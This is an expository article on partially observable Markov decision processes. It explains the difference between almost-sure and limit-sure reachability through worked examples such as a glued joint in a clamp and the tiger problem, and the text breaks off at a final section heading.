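# Success with probability one and success with probability arbitrarily close to one in planning under partial observation

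## Planning when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its world. The state changes at random in response to the agent's actions. After each action, the agent receives an observation, which may reveal much, little, or nothing about the new state. The agent must choose actions that serve a goal, such as reaching one state or avoiding another.

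Karl Johan Åström introduced the model in 1965, and Smallwood and Sondik studied algorithms for it in 1973. It became common in artificial intelligence after Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) presented it to that field in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their motivating example is a robot in a large office building. Its wheels sometimes overshoot, it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, and it may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor without knowing which. Other uses listed in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) are planning medical treatment under an uncertain diagnosis and dialogue systems that infer from noisy speech what a user wants.

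### The model

A POMDP consists of

- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions;
- a finite set of observations;
- transition probabilities, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- observation probabilities, where O(s′, a, z) is the probability that the agent observes z after action a has led to state s′;
- a start, which is a probability distribution over the states from which chance draws the initial one.

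"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent knows everything on this list. The only thing it doesn't know is which state the world is in, so learning an unknown model is a different problem. If every observation reveals the state, the POMDP is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Papers use slightly different formats (some attach one fixed observation to each state, for instance), but one can translate between them by adding states.

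For example, a workshop machine is either sound or broken, and its operator, who cannot look inside, can choose to run or repair it. *Run* makes one part, which the operator then inspects. During a run, a sound machine breaks with probability 0.1, and a broken machine stays broken. The part is good with probability 0.9 if the machine is sound after the run and 0.4 if it is broken. *Repair* always makes the machine sound but yields no part to inspect. At the start, the machine is sound with probability 0.8.

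### Histories, policies and memory

The operator can base decisions only on the history, which is the record of past actions and observations, such as "run, good part, run, defective part". A policy (many papers say "strategy") is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history. A deterministic policy always picks the same action after the same history, while a randomised policy picks a probability distribution over actions and draws the next action from it.

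Policies also differ in how much of the history they use. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) defines a finite-memory policy by a finite set of memory states, a rule that updates the memory state at each step, and a rule that picks the action from the memory state and the current observation. "Repair after every defective part" is memoryless, meaning it needs only one memory state, because the action depends only on the latest observation. "Repair after two defective parts in a row" needs two memory states, to record whether the previous part was defective. A policy that runs the machine once and repairs it, then runs it twice and repairs it, then three times, and so on, cannot be carried out with finite memory.

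Randomness can partly substitute for memory. Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor of four squares in which the third from the west end is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot starts on one of these three, each equally likely, and moves east or west; if it walks into a wall, it stays put. In the original the moves sometimes fail, but suppose for now that they never do. A deterministic robot without memory must make the same move on all three squares. If it always goes east, it reaches the goal from the two squares west of the goal, but from the easternmost square it pushes against the wall forever, so it succeeds with probability 2/3. If it instead tosses a coin at each step, it reaches the goal with probability one. A robot with memory can reach the goal without randomness by moving east, east, west, which takes at most three moves from any of the three squares.

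*Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) likewise says that, in practice, randomised memoryless policies are much more powerful than deterministic ones, though they can simulate memory only to a limited extent. According to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), if a target can be reached with probability above zero, a randomised memoryless policy is enough to do so, whereas a deterministic policy may need memory that grows in proportion to the number of states.

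With unlimited memory, however, randomised policies do no better than deterministic ones. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) prove this in *Randomness for Free* by fixing the results of all coin tosses before the first step, which turns a randomised policy into a deterministic one. The randomised policy's success probability is the average of the success probabilities of the deterministic policies produced this way, and at least one of them must do at least as well as the average. So if a randomised policy succeeds with probability one, some deterministic policy does too. The argument depends on the agent facing only chance. Against an opponent who chooses its own moves, a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one because it is harder to predict.

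### The belief

An agent's history of actions and observations keeps growing, and most of it has no further use. The agent can keep the useful part as a belief, which is its probability distribution over the possible current states given the history so far. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has the correct belief, further details of the history add no information about the current state.

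The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If the belief is b, the agent takes action a and observes z, then the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | a, b).

The sum is over all states s that the world may have been in before the action. The denominator is the overall probability of observing z, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

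Suppose that the operator runs the machine once and finds a defective part. The calculation has three steps.

| | Sound | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the run | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After the transition | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28 |
| Times the probability of a defective part | 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072 | 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168 |
| Divided by the sum, 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

One bad part has raised the probability that the machine is broken from 0.2 to 0.7, and a second in a row would raise it to about 0.94. If the first part had been good, the probability would have fallen to about 0.15, even though the machine could have broken during the run.

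For some questions the agent needs only the belief support, which is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. In the workshop the support is {sound, broken} before the run and after the defective part, and only a repair shrinks it, to {sound}. In the corridor, the belief can change a lot while the support stays the same. In the original version each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. After one step east without sight of the goal, the robot's belief in squares 1, 2 and 4 goes from a third each to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and after a second such step to 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The probability of the right-hand square rises with each step, but the support is still {1, 2, 4}.

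To update the support, the agent only needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, not their exact probabilities. If a broken machine made good parts with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.4, the support would update in the same way. If that probability were zero, however, a single good part would prove that the machine was sound. A POMDP with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports but infinitely many possible beliefs. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) point out in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* that an agent computing its exact belief at every step may need memory that grows without bound, so a policy that depends only on the belief may still not be a finite-memory policy.

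### Acting blind

If the operator cannot inspect the parts, every run gives the same empty observation, and the problem becomes a blind POMDP. The probability that the machine is sound after n runs without repair is 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.72, 0.648 and about 0.583 for the first three runs. The operator can calculate these values before switching the machine on. In every blind POMDP, the observations carry no information, so the actions alone determine how the belief changes, and a deterministic policy is a fixed sequence of actions.

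Computer scientists studied blind POMDPs under the name of probabilistic automata before they had a theory of POMDPs. A probabilistic automaton, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963, reads a word letter by letter and moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state and the letter. Some of its states are accepting. *Uniform Value and Decidability in Ergodic Blind Stochastic Games* (2024) uses "acceptance probability" for the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state when the word ends. If the letters are actions, a word is a finite plan carried out without observing anything. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats blind POMDPs and probabilistic automata as equivalent models.

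An automaton accepts a word according to the state it ends in, while the goals below concern whether a state occurs at any time. To connect the two, we add an action "stop" that sends every accepting state to a target and every other state to a dead end. A plan followed by "stop" then reaches the target with exactly the probability that the automaton accepts the corresponding word. Theorems about automata, including negative results, therefore carry over to POMDPs.

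### Goals and the value

A reachability objective requires the world to be in one of a set of target states at some time, with no deadline. A safety objective requires the world never to be in any of a set of bad states, so it fails exactly when the reachability objective with those bad states as targets is met.

Both objectives concern the state itself, so an agent can reach a target without knowing that it has. This does not affect the best achievable probability of success, because nothing the agent does after reaching the target can undo the success. Fijalkow and colleagues show that one can modify any POMDP, without changing this probability, so that the world stays in the target once it arrives and the agent receives an unmistakable signal of arrival.

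Each policy reaches the target with some probability. The value of the POMDP for that objective is the supremum, or least upper bound, of these probabilities over all policies:

Value = sup over all policies π of Pr(the target occurs at some time, under π).

A supremum is not always a maximum. In the workshop, with "broken" as the bad state of a safety objective, the supremum of the success probabilities is a maximum. The operator who repairs at every step keeps a sound machine sound and fails only if the machine was broken at the start, so this policy succeeds with probability 0.8, and no policy can do better. But suppose the success probabilities of all the policies in some POMDP were 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 1. Their least upper bound is 1, because none of them exceeds 1 and the sequence eventually passes every number below 1. The POMDP's value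 would therefore be 1, although every policy would succeed with probability less than 1.

The definition guarantees that for every epsilon greater than zero, some policy is epsilon-optimal, meaning that its success probability lies within epsilon of the value. In the sequence above, 15/16 is close enough for an epsilon of 0.1, but an epsilon of 0.001 requires going at least as far as the tenth member, 1023/1024. For a reachability objective, finite memory is always enough for an epsilon-optimal policy. If a policy reaches the target with probability p, the probability that it does so within n steps approaches p as n grows, so stopping the policy after enough steps reduces its success probability only slightly.

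### What a deadline changes

Much of the applied work on POMDPs avoids this difficulty by using a different kind of goal. The agent collects a numerical reward at each step and tries to maximize the expected total, either over a fixed number of steps (a finite horizon) or over an unlimited future in which later rewards count for less (discounting).

With a finite horizon, where only the first t steps count, a best policy always exists. Kaelbling and colleagues draw a deterministic t-step policy as a tree with an action at the top, a branch for each possible observation, and another action at the end of each branch, continuing for t steps. With two actions, two observations and three steps, the tree has seven positions, each filled by one of two actions, which makes 2⁷ = 128 policies. The number of policies grows rapidly with t but stays finite, so at least one of them has the highest value.

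Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, for some fixed γ below one. This is equivalent to assuming that the process stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its undiscounted value, and all rewards from step 100 onwards make up less than 0.003 percent of the largest possible total. Discounted problems also have a best policy, and because this bound holds for every policy, an algorithm can ignore the distant future and still approximate the best policy's value to any precision. On large problems, however, the computation may take far too long.

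A reachability objective sets no bound on how many steps matter, because reaching the goal at step one million counts as much as reaching it at step one. For any single policy, there is a step after which it is unlikely to reach the goal for the first time, but that step depends on the policy, and there may be no number of steps that is enough for all policies. For every policy, there may be another that takes longer and has a slightly higher probability of success.

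A value of one means that there are policies whose probability of success is arbitrarily close to one, such as 0.99 or 0.999 (limit-sure success). It leaves open whether any single policy succeeds with probability exactly one (almost-sure success).

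## Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure success

Almost-sure and limit-sure success are two of five standards for calling a goal achievable. Three of the five, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure success, come from the theory of games in which a player tries to reach a target and an opponent tries to prevent it. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) distinguished them for games in which both choose their moves at the same time. *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger) applies all three to players who see only part of the state, and adds a fourth, success with probability above a fixed threshold. The fifth and weakest standard is success with positive probability. A POMDP involves chance but no opponent, so the definitions are short.

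| Standard | Definition for a reachability objective |
|---|---|
| Sure | There is a policy π such that every possible course of events under π reaches the target. |
| Almost-sure | There is a policy π such that Pr(π reaches the target) = 1. |
| Limit-sure | For every ε > 0 there is a policy π such that Pr(π reaches the target) ≥ 1 − ε. |
| Above a threshold | For one given number λ between 0 and 1, there is a policy π such that Pr(π reaches the target) ≥ λ. |
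| Positive | There is a policy π such that Pr(π reaches the target) > 0. |

A possible course of events is an endless sequence of states, actions and observations in which every step has probability above zero. The table lists the standards from strongest to weakest, and each implies all those below it. For example, limit-sure success implies success above the threshold 0.95, because one can choose ε = 0.05.

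Success with positive probability is a very weak requirement. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* checks it with a graph that has an arrow from one state to another wherever some action can lead from the first to the second. If a path runs from the start to the target, a policy that picks every action with equal probability has some chance of following it, whatever the agent observes. If no path exists, no policy can succeed. With ten actions and a path of six steps, such a policy picks the right six actions with probability one in a million, which is still enough to meet the requirement.

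The threshold standard has two versions. The version above requires a policy that reaches λ, while the version in the survey by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger requires only that the value be at least λ. They differ only when the value is exactly λ and no policy attains it. When λ = 1, the first version is almost-sure success and the second is limit-sure success.

In their 2024 paper on small-memory policies, Asadi and colleagues argue for studying limit-sure success instead of picking a threshold because the right threshold is hard to choose when the model is simplified and imprecise. They give the example of randomised schedulers in embedded systems, where every thread should make progress with probability arbitrarily close to one. This is a good reason to analyse a system without fixing λ, but whoever runs the system must still choose one policy and so accept its probability of failure.

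### The order of the quantifiers

The definition of almost-sure success contains no ε, but we can rewrite it with one. The only probability that is at least 0.9, at least 0.99, at least 0.999 and so on without end is 1. So the two standards are

- almost-sure: there is a policy π such that, for every ε > 0, Pr(π reaches the target) ≥ 1 − ε;
- limit-sure: for every ε > 0, there is a policy π such that Pr(π reaches the target) ≥ 1 − ε.

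Almost-sure and limit-sure success differ only in the order of "there is a policy" and "for every ε". Suppose a client names the failure rate she will tolerate and an engineer supplies a policy that meets it. If success is almost-sure, one policy meets every rate, so the engineer can supply it before the client names one. If success is only limit-sure, he needs to know the rate first, and a stricter client may need a different policy.

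Almost-sure success implies limit-sure success, since the same policy works for every ε. The converse is false in general, because limit-sure success allows a different policy for each ε, and there may be no single policy that works for all of them. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all of them.

In *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between meeting a reliability requirement for one given failure rate, which is the threshold standard, and meeting it for every failure rate. Showing that a failure rate of 1 percent is possible does not settle whether 0.9 percent is.

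### Probability one without certainty

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that the first n tosses are all tails is 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the probability of never seeing heads is zero. Endless tails is still possible, because after any run of tails another tail is as likely as a head. If the tossing never stopped, some endless sequence of heads and tails would have to occur, even though each one has probability zero. An event of probability zero is therefore not always impossible.

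Tossing a coin until it lands heads succeeds almost surely but not surely. The same is true of the corridor robot that tosses a coin to choose its direction, because it reaches the goal with probability one but could push against a wall forever. The robot with memory, which moves east, east and west, succeeds surely.

Sure success doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. The agent must succeed even if every random event goes against it, so one can analyse the problem as if chance were an opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that the agent doesn't need a randomised policy. If a randomised policy succeeds surely, the agent can replace each random choice with any one of the actions the policy might have picked. The new policy allows only courses of events that the old one allowed, so it succeeds surely too.

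In practice, an almost-sure policy has no deadline for success. De Alfaro and colleagues show for their games that a player who can reach the target surely can do so in at most as many rounds as there are states. If the player can reach it only almost surely, no fixed number of rounds is enough, but the expected number is still finite (two in the coin example).

### Waiting and committing

When success is limit-sure but not almost-sure, every policy fails with a probability above zero. Asadi and colleagues prove that this case can occur in a blind POMDP with four states and two actions, *wait* and *commit*.

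Suppose a glued joint is in a clamp, and wet glue looks the same as set glue. The joint starts in state s₀, where the glue is wet. In state s₁, the glue has set. Waiting gives wet glue a chance to set, and committing means taking off the clamp. If the glue has set by then, the joint holds, which is the target. Otherwise, it falls apart for good.

| State | Wait | Commit |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (wet) | stay in s₀ with probability 1/2, move to s₁ with probability 1/2 | dead end |
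| s₁ (set) | stay in s₁ | target |

The original example works for any positive probabilities of staying in s₀ and moving to s₁. Setting both to 1/2 keeps the arithmetic simple.

After n waits, the glue is still wet with probability 2⁻ⁿ. An agent that waits n times and then commits therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which gives the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on from the definition of the value. Seven waits bring the probability of failure below 1 percent, and twenty bring it below one in a million. For every ε > 0, some number of waits brings it below ε, so success is limit-sure.

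No policy succeeds with probability one. In a blind POMDP, a deterministic policy is a fixed sequence of actions, so there are only two cases.

1. The sequence never contains *commit*. Then the joint stays in the clamp forever, and the policy succeeds with probability 0.
2. The sequence contains *commit* for the first time after n waits. Then the glue is still wet at that moment with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and in that case the joint falls apart. No later action can change this, so the policy succeeds with probability exactly 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

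Both are below 1. Choosing at random when to commit does not help. Chatterjee and colleagues showed that if a randomised policy succeeds with probability one, some deterministic policy does too, but none does here.

The same proof works if each wait sets wet glue with any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, with (1 − p)ⁿ replacing 2⁻ⁿ. When p = 0.01, the agent needs 459 waits for a 99 percent chance of success, compared with seven when p = 1/2. Success is still limit-sure but not almost-sure.

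Each wait brings the agent's probability for s₁ closer to one, but from the first wait on, its belief support is always {s₀, s₁}. The agent can therefore never rule out wet glue, yet it has to commit at some point to succeed.

### The jump in the limit

An agent without memory cannot count its waits, but it can still succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one. At each step it commits with probability e and waits with probability 1 − e. Let x be its probability of success from s₀ and y its probability from s₁.

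From s₁ nothing can go wrong. The agent commits sooner or later with probability one, as in the coin example, so y = 1 whenever e is above zero. From s₀, it fails if it commits at once. If it waits, it is in s₀ or s₁ with equal probability at the next step. Hence

x = (1 − e) · (x/2 + 1/2), which gives x = (1 − e)/(1 + e).

The agent succeeds with probability 0.818 for e = 0.1, 0.980 for e = 0.01 and 0.998 for e = 0.001. As e falls towards zero, this probability tends to one. At e = 0, however, the agent never commits, so its success probability is zero.

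The jump comes from y, which satisfies the equation y = e + (1 − e) · y. If e is above zero, however small, the only solution is y = 1. If e is zero, the equation reduces to y = y, and every number is a solution. The true probabilities are then the smallest non-negative solution, which here is zero, by a standard theorem about Markov chains that Asadi and colleagues use in their proof.

The jump is also visible in how long the agent takes. An agent with e = 0.001 takes a thousand steps on average to commit, so it has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding within the first ten steps. The probability of success before any fixed deadline falls smoothly to zero as e falls to zero. A smaller e helps only when there is no deadline. An agent with memory would save most of this time by counting to nine and then committing, which gives the same 0.998 chance of success after ten steps.

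So a series of policies can prove limit-sure success even though the policy it converges to is worthless. That limit policy doesn't show that a good series exists. If taking off the clamp ruined the joint whether or not the glue had set, the same series would still converge to "always wait", but the value would be zero. Any proof of limit-sure success therefore has to record how the policies approach their limit. Asadi and colleagues do this with what they call rank policies, which track how fast the probability of each action shrinks.

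### The same gap in games

The gap can also arise without hidden states. De Alfaro and colleagues use a game in which both players see everything. One player hides behind a hill and wants to get home dry, and his opponent has a single snowball. In each round, he chooses to hide or run at the same time as she chooses to wait or throw. If he runs when she throws, he gets wet and loses. If she throws while he hides, he can go home safely.

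Suppose he runs with probability p in every round. Whichever round she throws in, he is running with probability p. If she never throws, he gets home with probability one. So he can guarantee success with probability 1 − p, for p as small as he likes, but not with probability one. If his policy ever gives running a positive probability while she still has the snowball, she can throw in the first such round. If it never does, she can keep the snowball forever and he never leaves the hill. The proof has the same two cases as the one for the glued joint, and the same jump occurs at p = 0.

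In the example of Brice and colleagues, the cause is a lack of coordination. Two robots must get through a narrow door while a guard scans one of them in each round. If both cross at once, they break. If exactly one crosses and the guard is scanning the other, the team succeeds. In every other case the robots can try again. If each robot independently crosses with probability ε per round, the team succeeds in a given round with probability ε(1 − ε) and breaks with probability ε², so its overall probability of success is

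ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

If both robots could see the same coin, they could use it to choose which one crosses in each round. They would never collide, and the team would get through with probability one.

*A survey of stochastic omega regular games* reports that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide when the players take turns and nothing is random. When they take turns and there is randomness, almost-sure and limit-sure success still coincide. When the players move at the same time, all three differ.

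The gap between almost-sure and limit-sure success can arise even for an agent that sees the full state and has no opponent, if it must meet two requirements of different strength. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) proves this when one requirement must hold surely. For example, suppose a gambler wants to see heads but must eventually stop tossing the coin, whatever the outcomes. She can stop after at most n tosses and see heads with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, but to see heads with probability one, she would have to be willing to toss forever.

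### Three phrases that sound similar

Computer scientists say that an algorithm succeeds "with high probability" if its probability of failure goes to zero as the problem grows. Suppose that each of n machines draws a random label between 1 and n³. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of machines draws the same label with probability 1/n³, so the probability that any two labels clash is below 1/(2n). That is less than 5 percent for ten machines and less than 0.05 percent for a thousand. Limit-sure success instead requires that, for a fixed problem, changing the policy can make the probability of failure arbitrarily small. The labelling procedure does not allow this, because its failure probability is fixed for a given number of machines. Likewise, in a family of POMDPs whose nth member has value 1 − 1/n, success has high probability as n grows, but no member has limit-sure success.

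The confidence level of a statistical bound is a probability over the data. In machine learning, a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample ("probably"), the error of the learned rule is at most ε ("approximately"). Suppose a tester who knows nothing about glue tries the policy "wait seven times, then commit" on 300 joints, and all of them hold. If the policy's failure probability were 1 percent or more, 300 successes in a row would have a probability of at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 percent. With 459 successes in a row, the confidence would be 99 percent. More tests can bring the confidence as close to one as the tester likes, but the policy still fails once in 128 times on average. PAC bounds are easy to mistake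 for limit-sure success because they often have a similar form, "for every ε and δ there is a sufficient sample size". Limit-sure success, however, is a property of a known model and involves no sample.

Convergence in probability concerns one random process as time passes. A sequence of random quantities converges in probability to a limit if, for any margin, the probability of being further than that margin from the limit goes to zero. This is weaker than almost-sure convergence, which requires the sequence itself to converge with probability one. If a machine breaks down on day t with probability 1/t, independently of other days, and always runs again the next morning, then its condition converges in probability to "running". But because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the machine breaks down infinitely often with probability one.

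Asadi and colleagues mention almost-sure and limit-sure success together with the modes of convergence in probability theory, but the resemblance is loose. Each mode of convergence concerns a single process, which in a POMDP means a single policy. If the world stays in the target once it arrives, and the probability of being there at time t tends to one under some policy, then that policy reaches the target with probability one, so success is almost-sure. When success is only limit-sure, the probability of having reached the target levels off below one under every policy. In the glued-joint example, the probability that the glue has set tends to one under the policy "always wait", but the policy never succeeds because the joint never leaves the clamp.

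## Why hidden states make the difference: the tiger problem

In the glued-joint example, waiting changes the state. The gap between almost-sure and limit-sure success can also arise when the state never changes and the agent only gathers evidence about it. The standard example is the tiger problem. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) presented it, and Kaelbling and colleagues analysed it further in 1998. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a large reward is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. The agent can open a door or listen. Listening does not move the tiger. Each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the wrong door with probability 0.15.

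In the original game, the agent scores 10 points for finding the reward, loses 100 for finding the tiger and loses 1 each time it listens. After it opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again and the game continues. For a reachability objective, Fijalkow and colleagues consider it more natural to end the game when a door opens. The reward is then the target, the tiger is a dead end, and listening has no penalty.

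### What listening can achieve

Suppose the agent has heard the tiger L times on the left and R times on the right. These reports have probability 0.85ᴸ · 0.15ᴿ if the tiger is on the left and 0.15ᴸ · 0.85ᴿ if it is on the right. Both positions were equally likely at the start, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the tiger is on the left is the first number divided by the sum of the two. If the left leads by k = L − R reports, this simplifies to

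Pr(tiger on the left) = 0.85ᵏ / (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ).

Only the lead matters. Three reports of "left" and none of "right" are as strong as ten of "left" and seven of "right".

An agent can therefore listen until one side leads by k and then open the other door. It succeeds if the tiger is on the leading side, which has the probability p given by the formula for that k. The final lead towards the tiger's true side is k with probability p and −k with probability 1 − p, which averages k(2p − 1). Each listen increases this lead by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average, so the average number of listens is k(2p − 1)/0.7.

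| Lead k | Probability of success | Average number of listens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 |

Each increase of one in the lead multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A lead of eight brings the probability of failure below one in a million and takes 11.4 listens on average. For every ε > 0, some lead brings the probability of failure below ε, so success is limit-sure.

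Success is not almost-sure, however. As in the glued-joint example, it is enough to consider deterministic policies, and there are two cases.

1. The policy never opens a door, whatever the agent hears. Then it succeeds with probability 0.
2. After some sequence of n reports, the policy opens a door. Every report is possible for both positions of the tiger, so this sequence has probability at least 0.15ⁿ even if the tiger is behind that door. The policy therefore fails with probability at least 0.15ⁿ/2.

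This lower bound is about three in a billion for n = 10, and it is positive for every n. Until the agent opens a door, its belief support remains {left, right}, however unequal the two probabilities become.

The same holds for any accuracy strictly between 1/2 and 1, although the agent must listen more times when the accuracy is lower. If listening were right only 51 percent of the time, the agent would need a lead of 115 for a 99 percent chance of success, which would take about 5,600 listens on average. At 50 percent, listening would be useless and the value would fall to 1/2.

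An agent faces the same difficulty whenever it must find out which of two fixed situations it is in before it acts. Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a treatment that must work for two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. They model the populations as two MDPs with the same states but different transition probabilities. The agent sees the state but does not know which MDP it is in, and it must do well in both. In one of their examples, the agent can repeat an action whose outcomes have different frequencies in the two MDPs, and then must choose between two final actions. For every ε > 0, some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in both MDPs, but no policy succeeds with probability one in both.

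Raskin and Sankur also show that if an outcome has probability d₁ in one MDP and d₂ in the other, 2 ln(1/ε)/(d₂ − d₁)² samples are enough for the agent to guess the right MDP with probability at least 1 − ε. For the tiger, the two probabilities are 0.15 and 0.85, so this general bound gives 19 listens for an ε of 1 percent, although nine are enough.

### Three conditions

Three features of the game together produce the gap:

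- a mistake is irreversible;
- the evidence can become arbitrarily strong but is never conclusive;
- there is no deadline.

Changing any one of them closes the gap.

If the agent may try again after a mistake, it can find the reward almost surely in the original game, where the tiger is placed at random each time. Always opening the left door without listening is enough, because each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. If the tiger stayed where it was, the agent could open the other door after a mistake and would succeed surely. More generally, if the agent always has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps, whatever has happened so far, it almost surely succeeds if it keeps trying.

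The agent in the original game still has a reason to listen, because each mistake loses 100 points. Kaelbling and colleagues compute that, with discounted rewards, it should open a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. It then meets the tiger about 3 percent of the time. Waiting for a lead of three would reduce this to about 0.5 percent, but the extra listening would delay the next reward. Averaged over many rounds, the agent gets about 1.08 points per step with a lead of two and about 0.98 with a lead of three. If listening is right only 65 percent of the time, the agent following the computed policy waits for a lead of five, which takes about 15 listens, and still has a 4 percent chance of meeting the tiger. A best policy exists under this scoring, but an agent that follows it runs a fixed risk of meeting the tiger in every round.

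Suppose that a mistake is fatal again, but each listen has a probability of 0.1 of revealing for certain where the tiger is. The agent can listen until this happens and then open the other door. The probability that n listens reveal nothing is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to zero, so the agent succeeds with probability one, after ten listens on average. It does not succeed surely, because listening may never reveal the tiger. Any probability above zero gives almost-sure success. At 0.0001, for example, the agent would need 10,000 listens on average but would still succeed almost surely. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, use a version with probability 0.05 as an example of a revealing POMDP.

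Finally, suppose that no listen is conclusive and the agent has only ten steps. A best policy then exists, as it does for any finite horizon. Listening has no penalty, so one best policy is to listen nine times and then open the door on the side where the agent heard the tiger less often. This succeeds with probability 99.4 percent. The best probability is 85 percent with two steps, 93.9 percent with four, and 97.3 percent with six.

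Under a deadline, some policy thus always achieves the value, so if the value is one, that policy succeeds with probability one. It also succeeds surely, because only finitely many courses of events are possible before the deadline and each has positive probability, so even one that failed would make the success probability less than one. Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure success therefore coincide.

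If the agent can retry after opening the wrong door, or if listening can reveal for certain where the tiger is, some policy succeeds with probability one. If there is a deadline, the best success probability is below one. It approaches one as the deadline moves further away, but each deadline has a different best policy.

### When the agent sees the state

If the agent could see the tiger, it would open the other door and always succeed. Raskin and Sankur point out that almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide in every finite MDP because a best policy exists. For reachability, this policy can be deterministic and memoryless, meaning it picks one action for each state.

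The proof that a value of one is always attained starts with the good states, which are those whose value is one. An action's loss in a good state is the amount by which the expected value of the next state falls below one. An action with no loss can lead only to good states, because an average of numbers that are at most one can equal one only if all of them do. A finite MDP has finitely many state-action pairs, so if any losses are positive, there is a smallest positive loss, δ.

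1. From every good state, some route to the target uses only actions with no loss. Otherwise, from some good state, every policy would have to take an action with a loss of at least δ before it could reach the target. No policy could then succeed with probability above 1 − δ, which contradicts a value of one.
2. In each good state, let the agent take the first action on a shortest such route. If chance sends it somewhere else, it is still in a good state and can start on a new route. With n states, a route has at most n steps, and the agent completes it with at least some fixed probability c > 0. The probability that m attempts in a row fail is at most (1 − c)ᵐ, which tends to zero.

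The agent therefore reaches the target with probability one, and its action depends only on the current state. The proof uses finiteness to obtain a smallest loss δ and a smallest probability c.

An agent that chooses only actions with no loss may still never reach the target. In the glued-joint example, waiting has no loss even if the agent can see the glue, so the agent could wait forever. The second step prevents this by requiring each action to bring the target closer.

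### A process with infinitely many states

One can turn any POMDP into a fully observed process by treating the agent's beliefs as the states, since the agent always knows its belief. When the agent takes an action, it moves to one of the updated beliefs with the probability of the corresponding observation. Cassandra and colleagues show that a best policy for this process is also best for the original POMDP under discounted rewards. They add that a difficulty remains because the established algorithms for MDPs work only when there are finitely many states.

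In the tiger problem, each possible lead gives a different belief. The process therefore has a state for every integer, positive if the left leads and negative if the right does, plus one state for the reward and one for the tiger. From a lead of 0, listening changes the lead to 1 or −1 with equal probability. From 1, the lead grows to 2 with probability 0.85 · 0.85 + 0.15 · 0.15 = 0.745 and returns to 0 with probability 0.255. From 2, it grows to 3 with probability 0.829. As the lead increases, the probability of extending it approaches 0.85.

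The value is one at every lead because the agent can always keep listening before it opens a door, so listening has no loss. Opening the better door has a loss of about 0.5 at a lead of 0, 0.15 at 1, 0.03 at 2, 0.005 at 3 and 0.001 at 4. These losses approach zero without reaching it, so there is no smallest one, and the first step of the proof fails. Every policy that reaches the reward must accept a loss at some point. The agent can make that loss as small as it likes, but if it accepts none, it listens forever.

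A problem can have infinitely many reachable beliefs and still have no gap. In the version with conclusive listens, the lead can still take any value, but from each belief a further listen may reveal the tiger. If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, the proof for finite MDPs applies and there is never a gap. The corridor with reliable moves has only finitely many reachable beliefs. If the robot goes east twice without seeing the goal, the number of squares it could be in falls from three to two and then to one, and its belief gives equal probability to those that remain. Fijalkow and colleagues note that only finitely many beliefs are reachable in any POMDP whose transitions and observations are all deterministic.

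In the tiger problem, a lead of 1 and a lead of 100 give beliefs with the same support. A finite process built from belief supports instead of beliefs therefore cannot distinguish an 85 percent chance of success from near certainty.

### A gap with nothing hidden in the state

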